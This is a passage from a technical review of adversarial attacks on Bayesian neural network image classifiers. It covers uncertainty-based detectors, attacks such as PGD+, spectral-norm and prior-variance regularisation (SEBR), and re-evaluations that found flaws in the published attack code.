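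The detector did make attacks harder. Carlini and Wagner measured the average ℓ2 distance to a successful adversarial example, without fixing ε in advance. On MNIST the detector raised this distance from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10 the distance rose about fivefold to 1.1, which is still invisible. A perturbation that works on every dropout network needs to be about as large as one that transfers between separately trained models. Carlini and Wagner called the detector the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken, whereas Feng and colleagues list it as broken. The density score did worse on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals.

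### Total or epistemic uncertainty

In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) extended the idea to four kinds of BNN, including mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout. They attacked the loss of the averaged prediction, which is the right objective. As ε grew, accuracy fell and three measures of uncertainty rose: the entropy, the mutual information, and the share of weight draws that disagreed with the majority class. Random noise had a similar effect on uncertainty. They concluded that BNNs could be considered for detection.

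All of this evidence came from FGSM on MNIST. FGSM takes a single step, which often leaves an image in a region where the networks disagree, and only further steps push it to where they agree. The results therefore fit the pattern in Feinman and colleagues' data and are weak evidence of how well detection works against a determined attacker.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that a detector based on entropy would raise false alarms for genuine but ambiguous digits, whereas the mutual information stays low for them. To test this, they interpolated between pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Blending the pixels produced images unlike any in the data, and both measures rose. Interpolating between the digits' compressed codes in an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, produced plausible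 but ambiguous digits. The entropy rose for these too, but the mutual information stayed roughly constant.

They also explained why Feinman and colleagues' variance worked at all. If log p is replaced by its first-order approximation p − 1, the mutual information becomes the variance of the class probabilities, added up over the classes:

$$I(y; w) \approx \sum_j \operatorname{Var}_w\big[p(y = j \mid x, w)\big].$$

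For two networks with probabilities of 99%/1% and 1%/99%, the approximation gives 0.48, compared with an exact value of 0.64 in natural-log units. The approximation is rough, but it is large when the exact value is large.

Smith and Gal pointed out that if an attack makes the average prediction very confident in a wrong class, it also lowers the mutual information, which cannot exceed the entropy of that prediction.

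Their main experiment used photographs of cats and dogs and a large pretrained network with dropout before a new final layer. The results at ε = 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale were:

| Attack | Share of labels changed | AUC, entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 54.7% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Iterative | 91.7% | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Iterative with momentum | 90.7% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

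An AUC of 0.07 means the attacked images nearly always had lower entropy than the genuine ones. A detector that rejected unusually confident predictions would have scored 0.93, though an attacker could evade it by stopping the attack earlier. Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful.

Feng and colleagues found three faults in the code behind these results:

- Batch statistics leaked through the normalisation layers, because the program evaluated clean, noisy and attacked images separately.
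- The test counted noisy images as genuine, but the program clipped their pixel values to between 0 and 1 when the scale ran to 255. This destroyed most of the content and made the images very similar to one another. Their epistemic uncertainty was tiny, so the detector accepted them easily and its AUC rose.
- The attack applied the softmax twice.

With the faults corrected, selective accuracy stayed flat or fell as the detector rejected more images, so detection was no better than random. Epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues did not publish a corrected AUC, so the size of the drop is unknown. They also noticed that the gradients shrank during a 40-step attack. To get around this, they attacked the network with dropout off, then used 40 steps to lower the uncertainty with dropout on. This cut accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

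Smith and Gal did not claim that dropout was a convincing defence. When they mapped its uncertainty over the autoencoder's codes, they found "holes" where the network was confident about meaningless images. Combining several separately trained dropout networks filled some of the holes. They attributed the holes to dropout's crude approximation to the posterior and expected better inference to make attacks harder, which HMC can test.

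### PGD+, an attack on the label and the uncertainty

Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to defeat a classifier and its detector together:

1. Take the BNN's prediction on the clean image as the label to attack, so that the attacker does not need to know the true class.
2. Run 40 steps of PGD to increase the loss of the averaged prediction for that label, with ten weight draws per step.
3. Starting from the result, run 40 more steps that lower the entropy of the averaged prediction. The projection still keeps the image within ε of the original, so the second phase does not enlarge the attacker's budget.

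Suppose a clean image in a two-class problem has a 90% probability for the correct class, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. The first phase might raise the probability of the wrong class to 55%. This changes the label, but the entropy is now 0.99 bits, so the detector would reject this image before the clean one. If the second phase raises the wrong class's probability to 97%, the entropy falls to 0.19 bits and the detector rejects the clean image first.

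In preliminary tests, PGD+ was stronger than 80 steps aimed at accuracy alone or at a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty. The table shows average selective accuracy at the customary perturbation sizes, with total entropy as the detector's score:

| Dataset | Inference method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% |
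| MNIST | Mean-field | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% |
| MNIST | Function-space | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.22% | 47.73% | 41.30% |
| FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 75.31% | 31.92% | 28.89% |
| FashionMNIST | Mean-field | 62.03% | 30.68% | 24.92% |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space | 69.59% | 30.94% | 24.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 76.97% | 22.85% | 19.73% |
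| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field | 82.38% | 19.78% | 19.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 85.16% | 20.82% | 20.09% |

Some FGSM scores exceed 84.4% because FGSM leaves many labels unchanged. Every FGSM score is above 50%, so testing with FGSM alone would have supported Rawat and colleagues' conclusion. Function-space inference on MNIST had the highest score under FGSM and the lowest under PGD+.

Ordinary PGD already lowers ten of the eleven scores below 50%, although it reduces uncertainty only as a by-product. PGD+ usually lowers the scores further, but not for dropout on MNIST.

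HMC on MNIST is the exception, with a score of 60.16%. This is above random even though PGD changes almost every label, so HMC's predictions still tend to be more uncertain on attacked images than on clean ones. Feng and colleagues write that all methods come quite close to the minimum, but this one does not. HMC's errors were also less confident. Its average negative log-likelihood on the images the detector accepted was 4.45 under PGD+, compared with 10 to 11 for the other methods on MNIST.

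This partly supports Smith and Gal's view that better inference helps, but the benefit is limited. On FashionMNIST, HMC scored 41.30%, better than the other methods but worse than rejecting images at random. The attack may also be weaker against HMC for reasons unrelated to the posterior, such as noisier gradients. Repeating the second phase with more steps and more weight draws would help settle this. Feng and colleagues did not vary ε in their detection tests but suggest doing so in future work.

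Other researchers have begun to use PGD+ as a standard test. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) evaluates adversarially trained BNNs against attacks including PGD+ and one that maximises entropy.

### Making foreign images look familiar

BNNs are more often used to detect semantic shift, meaning inputs from classes that the model never learned. A digit classifier should be uncertain about a photograph of a shoe, for example. Feng and colleagues built test sets in which half the images came from the model's own dataset and half from a foreign one: clothing for the MNIST networks, digits for FashionMNIST, and house numbers for CIFAR-10. Every answer on a foreign image counts as wrong. They used PGD to lower the uncertainty of the foreign images and left the genuine ones alone. The average selective accuracies were:

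| Dataset | Inference method | No attack | PGD on foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 83.92% | 47.16% |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.88% | 20.01% |
| MNIST | Mean-field | 83.92% | 18.03% |
| MNIST | Function-space | 84.10% | 15.45% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 77.57% | 45.14% |
| FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.14% | 21.40% |
| FashionMNIST | Mean-field | 75.26% | 16.81% |
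| FashionMNIST | Function-space | 76.75% | 15.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.51% | 15.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field | 79.16% | 15.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 80.54% | 15.24% |

Without an attack, the MNIST detectors are nearly perfect. Under attack, function-space inference and all the CIFAR-10 networks score about as low as possible, ranking almost every genuine image as more uncertain than the foreign ones. HMC is again the least affected, but it falls below random on both datasets. The attack is easier than changing a label, because the attacker can make the network confident in any class.

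The practical harm depends on how the system sets its threshold. If it always refers the most uncertain 20% of inputs to a person, the attacked images push genuine ones into that group. With a fixed threshold τ, the genuine images pass as before, but the foreign images pass too.

An attacker can also raise uncertainty. Arce and colleagues pushed the predictions of a variational BNN for MNIST towards a high-entropy target. Even small perturbations severely undermined the network's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

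Galil and El-Yaniv combined both directions in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021). According to Feng and colleagues, the attack makes a network more uncertain about images it classifies correctly and less uncertain about those it gets wrong, without using foreign images. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and rejects the ten it is most uncertain about. If those ten are its mistakes, its accuracy on the rest is 100%. After a fully successful attack, it rejects ten correct answers instead, and its accuracy on the rest falls to 80 out of 90, or 89%. Accuracy on the full set stays at 90%, so monitoring only that figure will not reveal the attack. Galil and El-Yaniv's targets included Monte Carlo dropout. Unlike PGD+, their attack requires the true labels.

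Gaussian processes have the same weakness. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018), Grosse and colleagues attacked a Gaussian process classifier, targeting its uncertainty as well as its accuracy. Feng and colleagues credit them with the first demonstrated attack on Bayesian detection, although Carlini and Wagner had evaded detection based on dropout uncertainty the year before.

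### Detectors built for the purpose

The detectors described so far all use uncertainty that comes with the model. Deng and colleagues (2021) instead designed LiBRe, a Bayesian module that users attach to an existing network to detect adversarial inputs. Li and colleagues (2021) add Gaussian noise to all the weights of an ordinary network and examine how the values in its hidden layers vary. Feng and colleagues mention both methods but exclude them from their benchmark because they fall outside standard BNN inference, so the benchmark's PGD+ results are not evidence against either method.

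An adapted attack on LiBRe would work like PGD+, but with the module's score instead of entropy in the second phase. The detection rate against attacks that ignore the module is a poor substitute for this test. Carlini and Wagner examined a network with an extra output class for adversarial images, which caught 98.5% of their MNIST attacks when those attacks ignored the defence. When they attacked the defended network directly, every attack succeeded, and the average distance between the original and adversarial images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Of the ten detectors they examined, those that relied on a second neural network were the least effective.

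### Turning a detector into a classifier

Detection looks easier than correct classification, since the system only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr showed that the difference is smaller than it seems in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (2022). Suppose a detector is robust at ε. It accepts the clean image x, which the classifier labels correctly, and it rejects every input within ε of x that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker now moves x by at most ε/2 to a new point x′. The defender can recover the correct label in two steps:

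1. Search all the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts.
2. Return the classifier's label for that input.

The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any other input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label must also be correct. A detector that is robust at ε therefore yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The classifier is impractical because the search covers every point in a region with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For a BNN, the argument also requires fixed weight draws, so that the detector gives the same answer each time.

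The result means that a detector robust at 16/255 on 90% of CIFAR-10 images would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas the top network on RobustBench has 73.71%. The result does not rule out such a detector, because the implied classifier would be far too slow to use, but the claim would amount to a breakthrough in robust classification. Feng and colleagues conclude that high-confidence claims about detection should receive the same scrutiny as claims about robust accuracy. The AUCs that Feinman and colleagues and Smith and Gal reported do not imply any such classifier, because they measure detection only on the examples that particular attacks found.

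## Limiting sensitivity through the prior and the spectral norm

Ordinary Bayesian training does not make a network robust, so some researchers have tried to limit how strongly each sampled network reacts to a change in its input. They either choose a prior with a smaller variance or add a weight penalty to the training loss. Both methods rely on the same bound on how far a perturbation can move the averaged output.

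### A bound on the averaged output

The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ of a matrix W is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, the matrix diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, so its spectral norm is 2. Activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a Lipschitz constant of 1, which means that they never move two values further apart. If a perturbation of length ‖η‖ enters a layer, the resulting change in the layer's output therefore has length at most ‖W‖₂‖η‖. For a network with D layers, these factors multiply:

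$$\|f(x+\eta; w) - f(x; w)\| \;\le\; \|W_D\|_2 \cdots \|W_1\|_2\,\|\eta\| .$$

The averaged output of a BNN is f̄(x) = E[f(x; w)]. The length of an average change is never more than the average length of the changes, so

$$\|\bar f(x+\eta) - \bar f(x)\| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{l=1}^{D}\|W_l\|_2\Big]\,\|\eta\| \;=\; \prod_{l=1}^{D}\mathbb{E}\|W_l\|_2\,\|\eta\| .$$

If three layers have expected spectral norms of 2, 1.5 and 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 can move the averaged output by at most 1.5. The bound also holds for the averaged class probabilities, because the softmax has a Lipschitz constant below 1.

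*The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness* (Blaas and Roberts, 2021) states this result for any distribution over the weights, but the final equality requires the layers to be independent. Suppose that two layers each have a norm of 1 or 3 with equal probability. If the layers are independent, the expected product of the norms is 2 × 2 = 4. If the norms are always equal, it is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the product of the expected norms, which is still 4, is not an upper bound. The equality holds under mean-field variational inference, which makes all the weights independent, but the layers are generally correlated in the exact posterior, which HMC samples.

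The bound also does not account for cancellation between networks. In the linear model with two weights, w₂ was equally likely to be 3 or −3, so the average output did not depend on x₂. The bound averages the sizes of the slopes, so it still allows a slope of 3. Lowering the bound therefore means making the individual networks less sensitive, which is also a way to make an ordinary network more robust.

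### Distances and margins

The spectral norm measures perturbations by their ℓ2 length, but most attacks on BNNs have an ℓ∞ budget. On MNIST, where images have 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. On CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 pixel values, a budget of 8/255 allows up to about 1.7.

No classifier can be guaranteed robust to every ℓ2 perturbation of length 8.4 on MNIST. Two typical digits are less than 14 apart, so if they belong to different classes, some image lies within 8.4 of both, and the classifier would have to give it both labels. The spectral bound therefore cannot establish robustness at the customary ε for MNIST, however small the norms are. A matching bound for the ℓ∞ norm replaces the spectral norm with the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which is up to 28 times as large for a layer with 784 inputs.

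Robustness also depends on the margin between the correct class and its closest rival. If an ordinary network has Lipschitz constant L and a margin of m between its logits, the gap between two logits can change by at most √2·L‖η‖. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

$$\|\eta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L} .$$

Halving the weights and biases in the last layer halves both the Lipschitz constant L and the margin m. The safe distance depends on their ratio, so it stays the same, as does every decision the network makes, with or without an attack. A method that lowers the Lipschitz constant therefore improves robustness only if it reduces the margin by a smaller factor.

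### Lowering the prior variance

The simplest way to reduce the expected norms is to give every weight a zero-mean Gaussian prior with a small variance α². The KL term penalises each weight's posterior mean and standard deviation by (μ_i² + σ_i²)/(2α²), so a smaller α² increases the penalty.

Blaas and Roberts argue that every |μ_i| and σ_i then falls. Their proof considers the slope of the ELBO for one weight at a time, but all the weights change together when a network is retrained, so an individual weight could grow. A weaker statement is safe. At the best solution, the sum of μ_i² + σ_i² over all weights cannot rise when α² falls, because a heavier penalty on a quantity never makes its optimal value larger. This sum limits the spectral norms, since for a layer with mean matrix M and standard deviations σ_ij,

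$$\mathbb{E}\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(M_{ij}^2 + \sigma_{ij}^2\big)} .$$

The theory does not determine how small α² must be to make a useful difference. Blaas and Roberts point out that if only tiny values work, the result amounts to the obvious fact that a constant function is insensitive to its input.

The experiments used small fully connected networks with hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 neurons. The networks were trained with mean-field inference on 5,000 images from MNIST or FashionMNIST and tested on 1,000, with 100 weight draws for each prediction. Each network was attacked with three versions of 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.1, and the strongest result was kept. Two versions averaged the gradients of the sampled networks, and the third attacked the network whose weights were set to the posterior mean.

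To estimate the Lipschitz constant, they took every pair of test images, divided the change in the logits by the distance between the images, and kept the largest ratio. The results are averages over five random seeds:

| Dataset | Prior variance | Clean accuracy | Estimated ℓ2 Lipschitz constant | Loss under attack | Robust accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
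| MNIST | 0.01 | 10.0% | 0.0 | 2.3 | 10.0% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 94.5% | 3.7 | 3.6 | 23.6% | 28.3% |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.8% | 7.6 | 6.6 | 30.9% | 35.7% |
| MNIST | 10 | 93.3% | 32.6 | 18.5 | 20.5% | 25.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.01 | 8.8% | 0.0 | 2.3 | 8.8% | 100.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 83.4% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 6.2% | 16.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 1 | 82.7% | 12.7 | 19.0 | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 80.5% | 32.3 | 17.5 | 8.8% | 18.2% |

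A smaller prior variance lowered the estimated Lipschitz constant, but the data influenced the trained network much more than the prior did. On MNIST, raising the prior variance from 0.1 to 10 multiplied the estimated constant by about 15,000 in the untrained network but by only nine in the trained one.

With a variance of 0.01, the networks learned nothing. Their loss was 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, which is the loss of a network that gives all ten classes the same probability. No attack changed their predictions, because the output did not depend on the image.

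Among the networks that learned, a lower Lipschitz constant did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy. On MNIST, the network with a variance of 1 was 7.3 points more robust than the one with 0.1, although its estimated constant was twice as large. On FashionMNIST, robust accuracy was below 10% at every setting and differed by at most 2.6 points between settings. The standard error from testing on 1,000 images is alone about 0.9 points.

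The estimate of the Lipschitz constant may also miss the directions in which the network is most sensitive, because it compares pairs of real images. An attacker perturbs an image in those directions, which seldom lead to another test image. The true constant is at least as large as the estimate, and ranking the networks by it could give a different order.

Blaas and Roberts suggest that changes in the margin may have offset the lower constant, but they doubt this explanation because the loss under attack mostly fell together with the constant. The fall in loss is weak evidence against the explanation, because smaller logits alone can lower the loss under attack without improving robust accuracy. This fits the results on MNIST at variances of 0.1 and 1. For example, if an attack makes a two-class network wrong by a logit gap of 10, its loss is about 10. Halving the logits reduces the loss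 to about 5 but leaves the decision wrong.

Feng and colleagues summarise this study as showing a trade-off, in which small prior variances give robustness but a poor fit, and large ones give a good fit but less robustness. The table supports this only for the networks that failed to learn. As the prior variance increased from 0.1 to 1, clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset and robust accuracy rose.

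### Penalising the expected spectral norm

A small prior variance pulls every weight towards zero, whether or not it contributes to the spectral norm. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, instead proposed a penalty aimed at the norm itself. For ordinary networks, Yoshida and Miyato had introduced a penalty on the squared spectral norm of each weight matrix in 2017. The direct equivalent for a BNN would be to minimise

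$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{D}\big(\mathbb{E}\|W_l\|_2\big)^2 ,$$

where 𝓛 is the negative ELBO and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a single matrix M. It starts with a random vector u, multiplies it by Mᵀ and rescales the result to length one to get v. It then multiplies v by M and rescales again to get a new u. Each round turns v further towards the direction that M stretches most, and uᵀMv approaches ‖M‖₂. For M = diag(2, 1) and a starting vector with two equal components, the first three estimates are 1.844, 1.988 and 1.999.

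For a BNN, the direct penalty would require N power iterations on each of K sampled matrices, so the computation for each layer would be proportional to K × N at every training step. Spectral Expectation Bound Regularisation (SEBR), the method of Zhang and colleagues, replaces the expected norm with an upper bound that needs power iteration on only one matrix.

Write the weight matrix as W = M + G, where M holds the means and G is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviations A_ij. By the triangle inequality, ‖W‖₂ is at most ‖M‖₂ + ‖G‖₂. The expected norm of the noise depends on its largest rows, columns and single entries, which gives

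$$\mathbb{E}\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \|M\|_2 + c\Big(\max_i\|A_{i,:}\| + \max_j\|A_{:,j}\| + \mathbb{E}\max_{i,j}|G_{ij}|\Big).$$

Here ‖A_i,:‖ is the length of row i of the matrix of standard deviations, ‖A_:,j‖ is the length of column j, and c is a constant that does not depend on W. Zhang and colleagues took the part about the noise from a 2017 paper by Guédon and colleagues, who stated it as a conjecture.

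As an example, let M = diag(2, 1) and let all four standard deviations be 0.1. The terms are:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| ‖M‖₂ | 2.000 |
| Longest row of A | 0.141 |
| Longest column of A | 0.141 |
| Expected largest noise entry | 0.147 |
| Sum with c = 1 | 2.429 |

The expected norm is about 2.01, so here the noise adds less than 0.01 to the norm but 0.43 to the bound. The bound is much tighter when noise dominates. For a layer of 1,200 × 1,200 weights with zero means and standard deviations of 0.1, the bound is about 7.4 and the expected norm is about 6.9.

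### The constant that the penalty leaves out

Zhang and colleagues drop c from the penalty, arguing that it does not depend on the input and that training minimises the whole expression anyway. But c multiplies only the noise terms, so it determines how strongly the penalty acts on the standard deviations compared with the means. If c were 3, the sum in the example would be 3.29 instead of 2.43, and the noise would account for 39% of it instead of 18%.

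Without c, the penalty also may not be an upper bound on the expected norm. By a classical inequality, c = 1 is enough when all the standard deviations in a layer are equal, but training makes them unequal. Zhang and colleagues compared the sum with a sampled estimate of the expected norm while training a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST for 50 epochs. The sum rose and fell with the estimate and stayed above it by a roughly constant amount. In this network, training with λ = 0.01 lowered both, as they intended.

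### Training with SEBR

Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the negative ELBO on a batch of images.
2. For each layer, estimate ‖M‖₂ by power iteration.
3. Add the lengths of the longest row and the longest column of A.
4. Draw noise K times, take the largest entry each time, and add the average.
5. Square each layer's total, halve it, and sum over the layers.
6. Multiply this sum by λ, add it to the negative ELBO, and update the means and standard deviations by gradient descent.

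In the example, the layer's penalty before multiplying by λ is 2.43²/2 ≈ 2.95. Its gradient acts on only one entry of the mean matrix M, because the derivative of ‖M‖₂ is uvᵀ, which for diag(2, 1) is 1 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. SEBR therefore shrinks the 2 but not the 1, whereas the KL term with a zero-mean prior shrinks both. Once the two entries become equal, the penalty acts on whichever is larger at each later step.

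The published formula multiplies all the standard deviations by a single random number, drawn anew for each repetition. Zhang and colleagues' released code draws a separate number for every weight, as the theorem requires, but takes the largest value without first taking absolute values. In the example, the expected value of the noise term is 0.147 in the theorem, 0.080 in the formula if the repetitions are averaged, and 0.103 in the code. For large layers, the code gives a value close to the theorem's, while the formula's value is far too small.

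SEBR reduces the computation per layer from K × N to K + N. With ten noise draws and ten power iterations, training took 410.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 1,654.8 seconds for the direct penalty. Zhang and colleagues do not give the training time without either penalty, so it is unclear how much time SEBR adds to plain mean-field inference.

Convolutional layers need a further correction. The released function takes a two-dimensional matrix, so a convolution's four-dimensional weights must first be flattened. The flattened matrix and the convolution have different spectral norms because the filters are applied to overlapping patches. With 5 × 5 filters, each pixel can appear in 25 patches, so the layer may stretch a perturbation by up to √25 = 5 times the flattened norm. Lowering the flattened norm still lowers this maximum stretch, but the product of the flattened norms does not bound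 the network's sensitivity.

### Lower uncertainty as evidence of robustness

Zhang and colleagues also proved that SEBR reduces epistemic uncertainty. They consider a single linear layer in a regression problem, where epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the output across weight draws. For output i, this is

$$\operatorname{Var}\big[(Wx)_i\big] = \sum_j x_j^2 A_{ij}^2 .$$

The penalty never falls when a standard deviation rises, so one step of gradient descent with SEBR leaves each A_ij no larger than the same step would without it. If x = (1, 1) and the penalty's gradient lowers the standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.09, the variance of each output falls from 0.020 to about 0.016.

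The theorem covers only one layer and one step. After that step, the two networks have different weights and therefore different ELBO gradients, so the comparison is no longer guaranteed to hold. Real networks also have several layers with nonlinear activations between them. Nevertheless, in experiments with deeper networks, both epistemic and expected data uncertainty were lower with SEBR, on clean images and on images attacked at perturbation sizes from 0.05 to 0.3.

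Lower uncertainty would be a sign of robustness only on images that the network still classified correctly, because the sampled networks can also agree on the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues interpret lower uncertainty as further confirmation of robustness, but they do not separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones in their comparison.

The result also shows that SEBR works against the KL term of the ELBO, because it pulls each standard deviation towards zero rather than towards that of the prior. Unlike penalties on the variance alone, SEBR also shrinks the means, so a strong penalty would produce something close to an ordinary network with small spectral norms. Zhang and colleagues compared only BNNs with and without SEBR. They did not include an ordinary network trained with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, so it is hard to tell whether any gain depends on having a distribution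 over the weights.

### Reported gains

Zhang and colleagues tested a fully connected network (MLP) and the small convolutional network LeNet-5 on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and the larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives robust accuracy at some of the ℓ∞ perturbation sizes they used. The MNIST and FashionMNIST figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset and network | ε | FGSM, no SEBR | FGSM, SEBR | PGD, no SEBR | PGD, SEBR |
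|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 0.04 | 83.83% | 85.74% | 81.99% | 83.67% |
| MNIST, MLP | 0.16 | 8.97% | 43.69% | 4.20% | 9.54% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 55.98% | 60.27% | 36.53% | 49.20% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.14 | 18.16% | 22.55% | 9.88% | 12.33% |
| FashionMNIST, MLP | 0.1 | 24.29% | 31.65% | 19.18% | 29.67% |
| FashionMNIST, MLP | 0.2 | 1.99% | 4.59% | 0.44% | 2.71% |
| FashionMNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.04 | 40.82% | 46.03% | 32.81% | 39.92% |
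| FashionMNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 15.89% | 18.96% | 5.62% | 9.27% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.005 | 58.65% | 65.74% | 46.33% | 50.40% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.01 | 42.70% | 54.78% | 9.73% | 16.11% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.02 | 32.73% | 43.76% | 2.31% | 2.95% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.01 | 17.08% | 21.18% | 2.91% | 5.04% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.02 | 12.52% | 15.97% | 0.95% | 1.95% |

SEBR improved robust accuracy in every row, but the size of the gain depended on ε and on the attack. The largest gain was 34.7 points, for the MLP on MNIST under FGSM at ε = 0.16. Under PGD at the same ε, the gain was 5.3 points. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, the gain was 11 points under FGSM and 0.6 points under PGD.

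The PGD tests of these networks all used perturbations smaller than the customary sizes for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The largest was 0.22 on MNIST, where 0.3 is usual, and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, where 0.031 is usual. Even at these sizes, the regularised networks misclassified nearly every attacked image. The MLP's robust accuracy on MNIST at 0.22, for example, was 3.18% with SEBR and 1.55% without it.

Some of the gains are also uncertain because results varied widely between runs. For LeNet-5 on MNIST at 0.08, the average gain under PGD was 12.7 points, but runs deviated from their average by up to 5.9 points without SEBR and 10.8 with it, so the worst run with SEBR may have been less robust than the best run without it. The 10.5-point gain for the MLP on FashionMNIST at 0.1 is more consistent, since no run deviated from its average by more than 1.2 points.

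That gain came with lower accuracy on unaltered images in most cases. On FashionMNIST, the MLP's accuracy fell from 84.38% to 78.75%, and LeNet-5's from 87.45% to 84.83%. On MNIST, both networks lost only about 0.2 points. VGG16 lost 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and gained 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

The results also depend on λ. When Zhang and colleagues varied it on one network, robustness improved as λ rose from 0 to 0.02 and then got worse, because a stronger penalty prevented the network from fitting the data. They tuned λ for each task, using values from 0.01 for LeNet-5 on MNIST to 0.2 for CIFAR-10, but report no similar tuning of the prior variance for the unregularised networks. Blaas and Roberts found that changing only that variance moved robust accuracy on MNIST by up to 10 points among networks with nearly the same clean accuracy, so part of SEBR's gain could come from better tuning.

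### SEBR with adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues also combined SEBR with adversarial training on MNIST, using FGSM at 0.04 to alter the training images. For the MLP, the robust accuracies under PGD were:

| Training | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.16 | ε = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field inference | 81.99% | 4.20% | 1.55% |
| With SEBR | 83.67% | 9.54% | 3.18% |
| With adversarial training | 92.57% | 40.05% | 11.15% |
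| With both | 91.87% | 40.66% | 16.47% |

At ε = 0.16, adversarial training alone improved robust accuracy by about 36 points, compared with 5 for SEBR alone. Adding SEBR to adversarial training made almost no difference at that ε. It lowered accuracy slightly at 0.04, the perturbation size used in training, and raised it by 5.3 points at 0.22. That gain is uncertain, because individual runs deviated from their average by up to 5.7 points without SEBR and 3.6 with it.

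LeNet-5 showed a similar pattern. With adversarial training, adding SEBR changed its robust accuracy under PGD from 95.98% to 95.79% at 0.04, from 26.17% to 30.06% at 0.2 and from 6.85% to 8.78% at 0.44. Under FGSM, the gain for the MLP again looked much larger, from 9.94% to 33.09% at 0.3.

### The re-evaluation

Feng and colleagues trained the MLP on MNIST with the published SEBR code and found several faults in the attack. It took each gradient from one randomly drawn network instead of the averaged prediction, and it applied the softmax twice. The PGD step size was also far too large. Feng and colleagues give it as 10,000, but the code they reprint has 1e5 (100,000). The difference has no practical effect because both values are far above 2ε.

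They corrected the attack by averaging the probabilities of 20 networks before taking the logarithm. They also reduced the step size to a tenth of ε and kept 15 steps for PGD. Their first results, with the original attack, are within 2 points of the published figures wherever both exist, so they probably reproduced the model closely.

| ε | Attack | Published by Zhang and colleagues | Original attack, repeated | Corrected attack |
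|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | FGSM | 43.69% | 44.23% | 24.04% |
| 0.16 | PGD | 9.54% | 11.38% | 4.22% |
| 0.3 | FGSM | 24.54% | 25.30% | 8.63% |
| 0.3 | PGD | not tested | 3.64% | 0.04% |

A robust accuracy of 0.04% at 0.3, the usual perturbation size for MNIST, means that the network classified only about four of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. SEBR therefore does not make this network robust at that size. The corrected attack may not be the strongest possible either. Its fifteen steps of ε/10 can move a pixel by at most 1.5ε, so if PGD starts from a random point, as in the original code, some pixels cannot cross their full allowed range of 2ε.

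Feng and colleagues conclude that the regularisation brings no significant gain in robustness. But they give a corrected result only for the network trained with SEBR. Its low accuracy does not prove that there was no gain, because a network trained without SEBR could have been even less accurate.

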